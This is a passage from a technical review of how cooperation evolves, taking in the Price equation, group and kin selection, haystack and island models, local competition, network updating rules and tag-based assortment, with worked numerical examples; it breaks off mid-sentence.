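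If the cooperator gets no share and the other n − 1 members split b, the threshold is c/b at every group size. Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2012) derive this version in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* and credit the result to Hamilton. In both versions the threshold doesn't depend on the frequency of cooperators, so the invasion and persistence thresholds are equal, and cooperators either take over or disappear. Schonmann and colleagues point out that stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors are nevertheless common in nature, and they attribute some of these mixtures to nonlinear payoffs, such as payoffs that jump once enough members cooperate.

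### Selection within groups and between groups

In 1871, Darwin described a conflict between selection within groups and selection between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, he thought that a man ready to die for his companions would often leave no children, but that a tribe with many such men would defeat other tribes. George Price's equation lets us measure the two effects separately. Frank (1995) derives it in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* and shows how to apply it to groups.

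Let x be the share of cooperators in the population and x_g their share in group g. Let w_g be the average number of offspring per member of that group, and w̄ the average for the whole population. For groups of equal size, the Price equation is

w̄Δx = Cov(w_g, x_g) + E(w_g Δx_g),

where Δ means the change over one generation, Cov is the covariance across groups and E is the average across groups. The first term is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The second adds up the changes in the share of cooperators inside the groups.

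Both terms are easy to calculate for the public goods game. The average payoff in a group is (b − c)x_g, so the first term is (b − c) times the variance between groups, or (b − c)F × x(1 − x). Inside any group, cooperators earn c less than defectors. The second term is therefore −c times the variance within groups, or −c(1 − F) × x(1 − x). Adding the two gives

w̄Δx = x(1 − x)(bF − c),

so cooperators increase when bF > c. This is the condition derived above, because F = [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Stated in terms of F, the threshold is c/b whatever the size of the group.

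For example, take groups of ten with b = 3 and c = 1. Half the groups have eight cooperators and the other half have two. F is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, just above the threshold of one third. If each individual has two offspring plus its payoff, one group of each kind produces the following:

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
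| Offspring of cooperators | 27.2 | 3.2 | 30.4 |
| Offspring of defectors | 8.8 | 20.8 | 29.6 |
| Cooperators after | 75.6% | 13.3% | 50.7% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall because the group with eight cooperators produces 36 offspring and the other produces 24. In the Price equation, the between-group term is 0.18 and the within-group term is −0.16.

Hamilton rederived his rule from Price's equation in 1970 and applied the equation to groups in his 1975 paper "Innate Social Aptitudes of Man". He wrote that kinship is just one way that recipients of help can be genetically similar to the giver. This similarity is measured as a regression slope, and Hamilton concluded that "it is this positive regression that is vitally necessary for altruism". The blog post *Hamilton on group/kin selection* (2011) quotes the passage at length and notes that biologists have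 cited the 1975 paper both for and against group selection.

A 2022 essay from ProSocial World suggests that Hamilton did not see group selection in his original theory because inclusive fitness gives the outcome for the whole population without showing the conflict between selection within groups and selection between them. The two accounts agree on the outcome because F is both a measure of relatedness and a share of variance, so the threshold is the same whether the process is called "group selection" or "kin selection".

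### Weak altruism

When groups form at random, r is 0 and F is 1/n, so the condition bF > c becomes b/n > c. If this holds, cooperators spread without any assortment. With b = 3 and c = 1, it holds only in groups of two, where a cooperator gets back 1.5 from its contribution of 1. In groups of three, the cooperator gets back exactly 1.

In *A Theory of Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (1976) called the evolution of such traits "weak altruism". His thesis includes a 1975 paper on what he named trait groups, the small areas in which individuals feed, compete and face predators before they disperse. A caterpillar, for example, lives on one or a few plants, but the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. If the whole population were a single trait group, a trait would spread only if it helped its bearer more than it helped the bearer's companions. Wilson showed that if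 individuals settle at random in many trait groups, any trait that raises its bearer's fitness spreads, even if it helps the companions more.

A public good with b/n > c is a trait of this kind. A cooperator earns less than the defectors in its group, which is why Wilson called it an altruist, but more than it would earn by defecting. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 2, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defecting partner but 0.5 more than it would by defecting.

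Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, use "strong altruism" only for behaviour that an individual would do better to give up, everything else being equal, which in the linear public goods game means b/n < c. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) gives the same threshold, with cooperation becoming the dominant strategy once b/c exceeds the number of players.

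Weak altruism is therefore compatible with Bergstrom's proof that defectors win in randomly formed groups. The proof concerns prisoner's dilemmas, and a game in which cooperating is always the better choice for the individual is not a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of the term can reasonably say that selfishness would produce the same behaviour. Wilson thought the argument over altruism missed the fundamental question, which was whether populations maximise their collective fitness. It mattered less to him whether they did so by selfish or altruistic means.

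### Groups with few founders

If b/n is less than c, cooperators can spread only if the proportion of cooperators varies more between groups than it would between random samples of n individuals. This can happen when a few individuals found each group and their descendants fill it. Wilson gave the example of insects whose females settle on sites at random, N to a site, and lay equal numbers of eggs. If larvae have their mother's type, the proportion of cooperators among the larvae at each site is the same as among the females that settled there, so F stays at 1/N however many larvae hatch.

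With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation among the larvae spreads at two females per site but not at four. If two females lay 50 eggs each, a larva gets back only 0.03 from its own contribution, but 49 of its 99 companions are siblings. That makes r about 0.49, well above the threshold of 0.33 for a group of 100.

Maynard Smith's haystack model has few founders too, but cooperation rarely survives in it. Although Bergstrom's retelling has two founders per haystack, in the original a single fertilised female settles each one. She carries two genes for timid or aggressive behaviour, and her mate's sperm adds two more. Maynard Smith assumed that a single aggressive gene among these four would eliminate every timid one before the mice dispersed. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) criticises this assumption for putting the timid gene at the greatest possible disadvantage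 within groups. If a tenth of all genes are timid and mating is random, a timid gene in a new haystack has only a one in a thousand chance that the other three genes are timid too.

Wilson later simulated haystacks without this assumption, and Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, calculated relatedness in a similar model. A single mated female founds each group, her descendants breed there for a number of generations, and then the females disperse. Altruism occurs only in the generation that disperses, and its benefit goes to other members of the group, so the threshold is r > c/b.

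If the founder's own offspring disperse, r is one half because they are full siblings, and altruism spreads when b exceeds 2c. A second generation in the group raises r slightly, to 0.55 with five offspring per brood, which lowers the necessary b/c to about 1.8. If half the females also mate within the group before leaving, r is 0.71 and the necessary ratio is 1.4. In Wilson's simulations, altruists increased sharply at about these ratios.

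Relatedness (r) keeps rising if the group stays small, because chance gradually eliminates some of the founders' four genes. In groups held at 20 members, r is 0.66 after ten generations, 0.77 after 20 and 0.96 after 80. In groups of 50, it reaches only 0.85 after 80 generations. If groups grow exponentially, chance has little effect after the first few generations, and r stays close to 0.55.

The two models differ mainly in the strength of selection. Maynard Smith assumed large costs and benefits and many generations in the haystack, so selection within groups had time to remove every altruist from a mixed group. Taylor and Wilson assumed costs and benefits so small that chance changes a group's composition much more than selection does. They also restricted altruism to the last generation, so altruists bear the within-group cost only once per cycle. Having few founders guarantees large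 differences between groups at the start, but whether cooperators benefit depends on how fast defectors displace them before dispersal.

The number of founders can itself evolve. *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) treats this number as a heritable trait, as it is in many species, that evolves alongside the production of a public good.

### Groups linked by migration

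Groups that last for many generations can also differ because their members mostly descend from earlier members. Migration reduces these differences. In the island model, which goes back to Sewall Wright, a population consists of many groups of n individuals, and in each generation migrants from the population at large replace a fraction m of each group.

Schonmann and colleagues calculate r by tracing two members of a group back in time, assuming that each has one parent. They share an ancestor within the group only if neither is a migrant, which has probability (1 − m)². They may have the same mother, with probability 1/n. Otherwise they have different mothers, who share an ancestor within the group with probability r. Once r has settled at a constant value,

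r = (1 − m)² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r],

and solving for r gives

r = (1 − m)²/[n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²].

If m is small and n is large, r is close to 1/(1 + 2nm). When everybody migrates (m = 1), r is 0 and the model becomes Wilson's trait groups with random settlement.

For 500 individuals and a migration rate of 5%, the approximation gives an assortment of 1/51, or about 0.02, and the exact formula gives 0.018. Both are well below the public goods threshold of 0.33 for b = 3, c = 1 and n = 500. At this migration rate, b would have to be about 50 times c for cooperation to spread.

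Each group receives nm migrants per generation, which is 25 in this example. For r to reach one third, 1 + 2nm must equal 3, so nm must be 1. With a benefit three times the cost, cooperation therefore spreads only if groups receive fewer than about one migrant per generation. For a group of 500, this means a migration rate below 0.2%. The limit rises to almost 12% for a group of ten, partly because one individual is a larger fraction of ten and partly because a cooperator in a small group gets back more of its own contribution.

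The group that shares a benefit can be smaller than the group that exchanges migrants. Boyd and colleagues model hunter-gatherers who live in bands of 10 to 50 people, within ethnolinguistic groups of several hundred to several thousand. Each generation, bands form at random from their ethnolinguistic group, so relatedness within a band equals relatedness within the ethnolinguistic group. If the ethnolinguistic group has 500 members and 5% migration, relatedness is 0.02. A band of 10 then needs a benefit of about 8.6 times the cost, compared with 10 times if everybody mixed freely, and a band of 50 needs about 26 times instead of 50. Relatedness lowers the requirement by a larger proportion in the bigger band, but the necessary benefits are still high for both.

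### Competition between groups

The condition bF > c assumes that a group's extra payoff becomes extra descendants in the whole population. If every group contributed the same number of descendants regardless of its composition, the between-group term in the Price equation, (b − c)F, would be zero. Only the loss within groups, −c(1 − F), would remain, and cooperators would decline at any F below 1.

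Models meet this requirement in different ways. In the basic model of Schonmann and colleagues, groups compete directly. Each new group descends from an old one with a probability proportional to the old group's average fitness, so productive groups split and replace others. Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd show that the threshold stays the same if groups never replace each other but those with more cooperators grow slightly larger and send out more migrants. The threshold is also the same whether groups compete every generation or only occasionally, provided that cooperators incur the fitness cost only when groups compete, as with warriors who take risks only in wartime.

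Group size must be able to increase for the second mechanism to work. In the model of Boyd and colleagues, the effect of crowding on fitness has to be much stronger than selection on the cooperative trait, but weaker than the effect of migration. If crowding is stronger than this, altruism spreads less easily, and with completely fixed group sizes it cannot evolve. For this reason, they describe their results as a best case. Taylor and Wilson give a similar warning about their haystack model. If every group reaches the same maximum size before dispersal, helping changes which genes leave the group but not how many individuals do, and altruism could probably spread only in a completely inbred group.

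Grouping alone doesn't help cooperators in every model. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) also uses a linear public good. In its model, cooperators face the same threshold as in a population without groups if everybody migrates at the same rate, and they gain from assortment only if individuals adjust how readily they migrate. An F above c/b is therefore enough only if cooperative groups can expand at the expense of others. Competition among group members for the same places raises the threshold.

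## Why competition between neighbours raises the threshold

In the island model, low migration raises relatedness, but it also makes relatives compete for the same breeding places. If a helped sister raises two more offspring, and they take places that the helper's own offspring would have had, the gene the sisters share becomes little more common.

Hamilton noted in 1964 that altruism spreads more slowly if a population consists of batches of fixed size, each with a fixed pool of reproductive potential. By 1971 he was calling models without long-range migration or expansion "rather hostile to altruism". Taylor (1992) recounts these remarks in a paper on inclusive fitness. In 1992, David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues simulated females breeding on a grid and found that, at every dispersal rate, altruism needed the same benefit as in a fully mixed population. Taylor explained why in *Altruism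 in viscous populations* (1992).

### Taylor's cancellation

Taylor's model is an island model in which every group has exactly n breeding places. In its simplest version, females reproduce without mating, and each generation goes through four steps:

1. The n females of a group interact. An altruist gives up c offspring, and the females of her group, including her, have b more offspring between them.
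2. Each female has a large number of offspring and dies.
3. Each offspring moves to a distant group with probability m.
4. In every group, locals and immigrants compete for the n places.

An altruistic act changes the numbers of three sets of offspring, and Taylor weights each set by its relatedness to the altruist. The relatedness between a female and a random offspring born in her group, her own included, is the F of the earlier sections. In a group of ten with 5% migration, F is 0.53. With b = 3 and c = 1, the accounts are:

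| Offspring | Change in number | Relatedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altruist's own, lost to the cost | −c = −1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Born in the group because of the benefit | b = 3 | F = 0.53 | 1.60 |
| Displaced by the extra offspring | −(1 − m)(b − c) = −1.9 | (1 − m)F = 0.51 | −0.96 |
| Total | | | −0.36 |

Without the third row the total would be 0.60, and altruism would spread. The act adds two offspring to the group, 95% of them stay, and each one that stays displaces a competitor. Since 95% of the competitors were also born in the group, most of the displaced offspring are the altruist's relatives.

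Changing the migration rate does not rescue altruism. The previous section's formula for relatedness under migration, written in terms of F, is

F = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − m)²F,

and substituting this into the accounts turns the total into

[1 − (1 − m)²F] × (b/n − c).

The first factor is positive whenever anybody migrates, so altruism spreads only if b/n > c, that is, only if the altruist gets back more than she gives. In a group of ten, b must exceed 10c at every migration rate. When groups of ten with 5% migration compete as wholes, as in the previous section, b need only exceed about 1.9c. Low migration does slow the altruists' decline, since the total is −0.70 when everybody migrates and −0.36 when 5% do.

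The cancellation is easiest to see when the altruist gets no share of her own benefit. Her companions' offspring are related to her by r = (1 − m)²F, so the b extra offspring are worth br to her. The b − c offspring added to the group displace relatives worth (b − c)r. What remains is

br − (b − c)r − c = −c(1 − r),

and the benefit has dropped out. Any fall in migration that makes the helped offspring closer relatives makes the displaced ones closer relatives too, by exactly the same amount. Taylor obtained the same condition, b/n > c, for species with two sexes, including ants and bees, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs.

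The result depends on when in the life cycle individuals help each other. Suppose the helpers are the young, k to each mother, and they help each other just before dispersing. Helping still spreads if b/n > c, where n is the number of mothers, but kn individuals now share the benefit. With two mothers and five young each, a helper with b = 3 and c = 1 gets back only 0.3, but helping spreads because b/n is 1.5. Taylor concluded that altruism does best just before a population mixes, which is also when it occurs in the haystack model of Taylor and Wilson.

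### The price of crowding

Taylor's groups cannot grow at all. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, let groups exceed their usual size at a price. They describe the price by the strength of local regulation, λ. In a group 10% above its usual size, each member's fitness falls by 10% times λ, or by 5% if λ = 0.5. Migration also brings group sizes back to normal, because larger groups send out more migrants. For the linear public goods game in large groups, cooperators increase when

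R(b + Q(b − c)) > c,

where R now stands for relatedness within the group, not for the reward payoff, and

Q = −1/(1 + 2mₑ/λ), with mₑ = m(1 − m/2)/(1 − m)².

The quantity mₑ is close to m when migration is low.

Q runs from 0 to −1 and measures how much earlier help harms the present members of a group. A cooperator's ancestors, who also cooperated, have usually lived in its group for something like 1/m generations, and their help added members. If migration is much stronger than local regulation, the extra members leave and reproduce elsewhere, so Q is near 0 and the condition is Hamilton's rule. If local regulation is much stronger, the extra members stay, and crowding cancels the whole net gain, b − c, that cooperators bring to their group, so Q is near −1.

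Rearranging the condition gives R > c/(b + Q(b − c)), or R > 1/(3 + 2Q) when b = 3 and c = 1.

| Migration rate m | Local regulation λ | Q | Threshold for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.5 | −0.68 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.82 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 1 | −0.90 | 0.84 |
| Much weaker than λ | | −1 | 1 |

At Q = −1 the threshold is 1 whatever the benefit, because b + Q(b − c) is then simply c.

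More migration brings Q closer to 0, but it also lowers R, so the table alone can't show whether cooperators gain from it. Putting Q and the earlier approximation for relatedness, 1/(1 + 2nm), into the condition gives, for low migration,

b/c > 1 + n(λ + 2m).

Migration and local regulation therefore both raise the benefit needed for cooperation to spread, and both matter more in larger groups. Without local regulation, groups of 20 with 5% migration need a benefit of 3 times the cost, but they need 13 times the cost if λ = 0.5. Reducing migration cannot bring the required ratio of benefit to cost below 1 + nλ, which is 11 in this case.

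Schonmann and Boyd's simulations fit the formula well. In one of them, a million groups of about 80 exchanged 5% of their members each generation, and the benefit was 16 times the cost. Without local regulation, a benefit of 9 times the cost would have been enough for cooperators to spread. With λ = 0.5 the formula requires 49 times the cost, and cooperators fell from 10% of the population to 7% in 1,100 generations. With λ = 0.05 it requires 13 times the cost, and cooperators rose to 12%.

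When λ is 1 and migration is very low, the necessary ratio is about n + 1, close to Taylor's n, but Schonmann and Boyd warn against treating the two results as the same. In their model, companions receive the full benefit, but crowding caused by earlier cooperators cancels it. In Taylor's model, groups have a fixed size, so there is no crowding from the past and Q is 0. There, b and c are changes in the number of young, and competition for places cancels the benefit within one generation. By the time the young are adults, a cooperator in a large group with low migration has raised its companions' combined fitness by only about c, which is too little to outweigh its own cost when relatedness is below 1.

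### What relaxes local competition

For altruism to spread, competition must extend over a wider area than help. Migration by individuals widens competition but also separates relatives, and in Taylor's model the two effects cancel. Gardner and West (2006), in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*, analysed a way round this called budding, in which individuals disperse in groups. Relatives then stay together while their group competes with strangers. Budding occurs at every level of biological organisation, from early protocells to vertebrates that breed cooperatively.

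Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) tested both predictions experimentally in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*. Budding dispersal favoured cooperation, but limited dispersal alone did not, because it increased local competition along with relatedness, as Taylor had predicted.

Competition between whole groups has the same effect in theory. If productive groups replace others, as in the previous section, Schonmann and Boyd's condition holds with Q = 0 and the threshold for R returns to c/b. They expect the condition also to hold when groups split, or die out and leave space for others, with a value of Q that depends on the details.

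Groups can also escape some of the competition by growing. Lehmann, Perrin and Rousset (2006), in *Population Demography and the Evolution of Helping Behaviors*, found that competition among kin falls greatly if help lets a group expand, but that chance changes in group size did not make it easy for helping to evolve. In groups that were too small because they had too few offspring, helping evolved only under stringent conditions, unless individuals did better in larger groups. In groups that already had more offspring than was best for their size, helping could evolve only if it made crowding less harmful.

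Individuals may also respond to crowding by leaving. In Taylor's model, everybody disperses with the same fixed probability. Kanwal and Gardner (2022) instead let dispersal depend on local density in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, and low overall dispersal then did promote altruism. Extra offspring in a helpful group raise its density, and those that leave as a result no longer compete with their relatives. More generally, dispersal shifts competition from local to global (Lehmann and Rousset, 2010, *How life history and demography promote or inhibit the evolution of helping*).

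### Neighbours on a network

Help and competition can also be local without any groups. In a network, each individual occupies one site and interacts only with the neighbours it is linked to. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the donation game on networks where everybody has k neighbours. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. They used death–birth updating, in which a random individual dies at every step and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site in proportion to their fitness. Selection is weak, meaning that the game changes fitness only slightly.

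In a population of N, a single individual of a type with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues count cooperation as favoured if a lone cooperator has a better chance than that. In large populations, this happens when

b/c > k.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation succeeds on a ring, where everybody has two neighbours. It is exactly at the threshold with three neighbours and fails with four.

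The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because offspring settle next to their parents, under weak selection the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has among its own. It therefore receives b more than the defector but loses kc by cooperating, so it is more likely to fill the site if b > kc.

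Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the rule resembles Hamilton's, with 1/k in the place of relatedness. The assortment in their model is a little higher than 1/k, however. One extra cooperator among k − 1 neighbours means that P(C|C) − P(C|D) = 1/(k − 1), so r is one half with three neighbours and one third with four. In terms of r, the rule b/c > k becomes

r > c/(b − c).

For b = 3 and c = 1, local competition raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5. The previous occupant of the vacant site was a neighbour of both competitors and gave both the same amount, so only the remaining k − 1 neighbours can give the cooperator an advantage.

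Small changes in the order of events alter the threshold. If an individual either copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy, each with a probability proportional to fitness, b/c must exceed k + 2. Under birth–death updating, an individual is first chosen to reproduce from the whole population in proportion to fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Cooperation fails under this rule however large the benefit, because the competitors at the edge of a cluster of cooperators are now a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and only the cooperator loses fitness by helping.

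A population may mix the two orders. Zukewich and colleagues proved that if a share δ of the steps are death–birth and the rest are birth–death, cooperation needs b/c to exceed k/δ (recounted in Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Mixed updating in structured populations*). On a ring, where k = 2, with b = 3 and c = 1, more than two thirds of the steps must be death–birth.

Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, argue that the network rule is a case of kin selection rather than a new route to cooperation, since offspring settle nearby, which makes neighbours relatives. They derived the rule from inclusive fitness and asked why the benefit does not cancel as it does in Taylor's model. The difference that matters is that all of Taylor's adults die at once, whereas on the network one individual dies at a time, so generations overlap. Survivors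 stay next to their relatives, which raises relatedness between those who help each other.

Their derivation also gives the rule for a finite population in which all positions are equivalent:

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

With 100 individuals and ten neighbours each, b/c must exceed 12.25 instead of 10, and with 500 individuals it must exceed about 10.4. This agrees with the simulations of Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the gap narrowed as the population grew. If everyone is linked to at least half the population, cooperation can't be favoured.

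### Networks of any shape

People and animals differ in how many neighbours they have and how often they meet each of them. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold under death–birth updating and weak selection for any network, with links of any strength:

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁), provided that t₃ is greater than t₁.

The ancestral lines of two individuals, traced back from site to site, eventually meet in a common ancestor. The average time this takes is t₁ for individuals one random step apart on the network, t₂ for two steps and t₃ for three. The longer it takes, the longer the two individuals can be expected to differ in type while a new type is spreading or dying out. Under death–birth updating, a cooperator's competitors are two steps away, on the other side of an empty site. The cooperator bears the cost of cooperating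 more often than they do, which puts it at a disadvantage of ct₂. It also receives more help, worth b(t₃ − t₁), because its own neighbours are one step away and its competitors' neighbours are three steps away. The threshold is the value of b/c at which the disadvantage and the extra help are equal.

On a star, where everybody is linked only to a central hub, t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the necessary ratio to 2.5. Allen and colleagues also calculated this ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible in 71% of them, and the necessary ratio was always above the average number of neighbours. The ratio could differ widely between networks with the same numbers of neighbours.

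Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each individual picks a partner in proportion to the strength of its links. In many networks, b/c must exceed 1/p, where p is an average of the chance that the chosen partner would pick that individual in return. With k equal links, p is 1/k, so b/c must exceed k, as in the simple rule. If everybody has five equally strong links, b/c must exceed 5. If one of the five is five times as strong as each of the others, and the strong links join people in pairs, b/c need only exceed 2.8. The same effect appears in data on Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. A network of every observed association behaved like a well-mixed population, while one that emphasised preferred companions could support cooperation.

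These results are exact only for weak selection, although Allen and colleagues found them accurate in simulations with costs of up to 2.5% of fitness. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) list other limits in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*. The original derivation of b/c > k ignores links between an individual's neighbours, and the exact method needs so much computation that the largest population they found in the literature had about 5,000 members. Both methods also deal only with which type eventually takes over. In the 2026 paper's simulation on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, one type soon took over under weak selection, but when selection was ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patches.

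### Unequal ties under birth–death updating

Under birth–death updating, cooperation fails on every network whose links are equally strong and whose sites all have the same number of neighbours. Chowdhury (2026) proved in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* that it does not fail on all networks. For any network of at least six sites that contains a path through all of them, and any b/c above 1, one can choose link strengths so that, under weak selection, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over cooperators.

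The construction turns competition between neighbours into competition between groups. On a path of six sites, the links divide the individuals into two sets of three. Each set contains one protected site, which sends offspring to its neighbour but rarely receives any back. The other two sites soon take on the protected site's type, and the set then keeps that single type for a long time. Three cooperators earning about b − c each then compete with three defectors earning about 0. Models in which whole groups replace each other escape local competition in the same way, but here the number of individuals never changes.

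The links must become more and more unequal as b/c approaches 1, and takeover is slow because nearly every birth replaces an individual with another of the same type. Smaller networks are less favourable to cooperation. If the first cooperator appears at a random site on a path of five sites, b/c must exceed 7 even with the best choice of links. If it appears as a mutant among the newborn, cooperation on this path is never favoured, because births seldom fill the protected sites from which a new type could spread.

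## Assortment by recognition and choice of partner

In families and on networks, cooperators meet each other because they share ancestors and stay close to home. Individuals can also produce assortment by choosing whom to meet or whom to help. This kind of assortment depends on how common cooperators are. A carrier's full sibling has a gene for helping about half the time, however rare the gene is, but a rare cooperator that looks for partners among strangers may find no other cooperator.

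Because r now varies with x, the share of cooperators, it can be too low for cooperators to spread when they are rare but high enough once they are more common.

### Partly reliable cues

Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considered voluntary matching when cues reveal a person's type imperfectly. Suppose a cooperator looks trustworthy with probability h and a defector with a lower probability f, and everyone sees the same cues. Everyone wants a trustworthy-looking partner, so people who look trustworthy pair up with each other and leave the rest to pair up among themselves. If m = hx + f(1 − x) is the share of people who look trustworthy, the definition of r gives

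r = (h − f)² × x(1 − x)/[m(1 − m)].

This is the square of the correlation between being a cooperator and looking like one.

If the cues are right 90% of the time for both types (h = 0.9, f = 0.1), r is 0.64 in a population with 50% cooperators. With 1% cooperators it is only 0.07, because eleven out of twelve people who look trustworthy are defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, r exceeds one third only when cooperators make up between 7.6% and 92.4% of the population. Below this range they die out, and within it they increase to 92.4%. They stop there because most people who look untrustworthy are then cooperators too, so defectors often get cooperators as partners. If the cues are right less than 79% of the time, r never reaches one third.

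Whether cooperators can invade depends much more on how rarely defectors are mistaken for cooperators than on how easily cooperators are recognized. If f is 0, r is close to h when cooperators are rare, so they can invade when h exceeds c/b. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.01, cooperators must make up about 0.7% of the population before they can spread.

Bergstrom (2012), in *Models of Assortative Matching*, compares the model with a constant index to one in which individuals meet at random but match more readily with their own type. In this model too, r approaches zero as cooperators become rare. If individuals accept the other type only one time in ten, and the make-up of the pool of candidates doesn't change, r is 0.09 with 1% cooperators and one third with about 5%.

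### Sampling several candidates

Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza modelled choice of partner in 1982 under the name selective assortment, and Izquierdo and colleagues extended their model to any number of strategies. A player looks at k random candidates and picks one of its own type if there is one. A cooperator fails to find a cooperator only if all k candidates are defectors, and a defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k are cooperators. Therefore

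r = 1 − (1 − x)^k − x^k.

With one candidate, r is 0. With more candidates, r is highest when half the population cooperates and falls to 0 at both ends. With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives these ranges:

| Candidates (k) | Highest r | Cooperators increase when their share is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 21% to 79% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13% to 87% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 8% to 92% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 4% to 96% |

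When r is small, it is roughly kx. If one individual in a thousand cooperates, a cooperator has to look at about 400 candidates for r to reach one third. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that no sample size makes full cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector has only cooperators to choose from.

Defectors in the model prefer other defectors, which is odd because they would earn more with a cooperator. If defectors also looked for cooperators, and the payoff went to the chooser, both types would find cooperators equally often and r would be 0 at every frequency. Everyone prefers cooperators in Bergstrom's model too, but both partners must agree to a match. Individuals who meet repeatedly can also leave a partner who defects, and reputation can serve as a cue.

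### Tags and green beards

An individual may also meet others at random and help only some of them. In 1964, Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Richard Dawkins later named this a green-beard gene, after the mark in his example. Carriers help only each other, so relatedness between helper and recipient at this gene is 1, and the gene spreads whenever b exceeds c. It can also invade, because a rare carrier that meets no other carriers gives no help and loses nothing. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) gives a real example, the *FLO1* gene of budding yeast, which makes cells stick preferentially to their own kind and form cooperative clumps.

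The assortment disappears if a mutant cheats by growing the beard without helping. Let y be the share of helpers among bearded individuals, with b = 3 and c = 1. When two bearded individuals meet, a helper earns 3y − 1 on average and a cheat earns 3y. Helpers do better than beardless individuals, who earn 0, when y is above one third, but cheats always do better than helpers. The beard therefore spreads while y falls, until having a beard is a poor predictor of helping.

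*Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) simulates a population in which nothing prevents such cheating, because separate genes control the mark, or tag, and the behaviour. The 2,000 individuals live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites and interact with their neighbours. Each has one of four tags. One gene determines whether it helps neighbours with its own tag, and another whether it helps neighbours with a different tag. Helping lowers an individual's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03, so b is three times c. Offspring settle as close to their parent as they can.

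After 2,000 periods, 77% of individuals helped only neighbours with their own tag, and 91% of all choices were cooperative. When individuals could not tell the tags apart, cooperation fell to 15.6%. It fell below 1% if offspring settled at random or individuals interacted at random. Tags therefore worked only in combination with local descent, by helping individuals tell close relatives from other neighbours. Cooperation stayed above 75% even when individuals misjudged one partner in ten.

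Axelrod and colleagues explain why defectors did not take over. A defector does well inside a cluster of helpers that share its tag, because it receives help from all sides. But where a cluster of helpers borders a cluster of defectors with another tag, the helpers receive help from their own side and the defectors receive none, so the helpers expand. Defectors lose ground in this way as long as several tags remain in the population.

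They also calculated relatedness separately for neighbours with the same tag and with different tags. Helping one's own tag spreads if same-tag relatedness is above c/b, and refusing to help other tags spreads if different-tag relatedness is below c/b. Same-tag relatedness rose from 0 to 0.63 in the first 25 periods, then declined to 0.33, almost exactly c/b. Different-tag relatedness was about −0.05 at the end. Same-tag relatedness declined because the clusters grew. In a large cluster, most births happen in the interior, where there is little room, so offspring settle further from their parents and neighbours are less closely related. The success of helpers therefore lowers relatedness until it reaches the threshold.

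### Matching on several traits

In Kroumi's model, everybody meets everybody and there is no local descent. Each individual has n visible traits, each of them a whole number. A cooperator helps a partner with probability e^(−αd), where d is the number of steps by which their traits differ and α measures how sharply the cooperator discriminates. Occasionally an offspring's traits differ from its parent's by one step, or it picks its strategy at random. Selection is weak, and it favours cooperation if cooperators average more than half of the population over the long run. Because mutation keeps supplying both types, this threshold is not an invasion threshold in the earlier sense.

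In a large population, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > (Z − H)/(G − H).

Take three random individuals in a population without selection. Z is the chance that the first would be willing to help the second if the first were a cooperator. G is the chance that this is true and the two have the same strategy. H is the chance that this is true and the second has the same strategy as the third. The inverse, (G − H)/(Z − H), measures how much more often a recipient's strategy matches the helper's than a random individual's, on a scale where 1 means it always matches the helper's. This is relatedness among those who receive help, so the condition is Hamilton's rule.

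Kroumi proved that the threshold falls with every additional trait. In the limit of very many traits, it becomes

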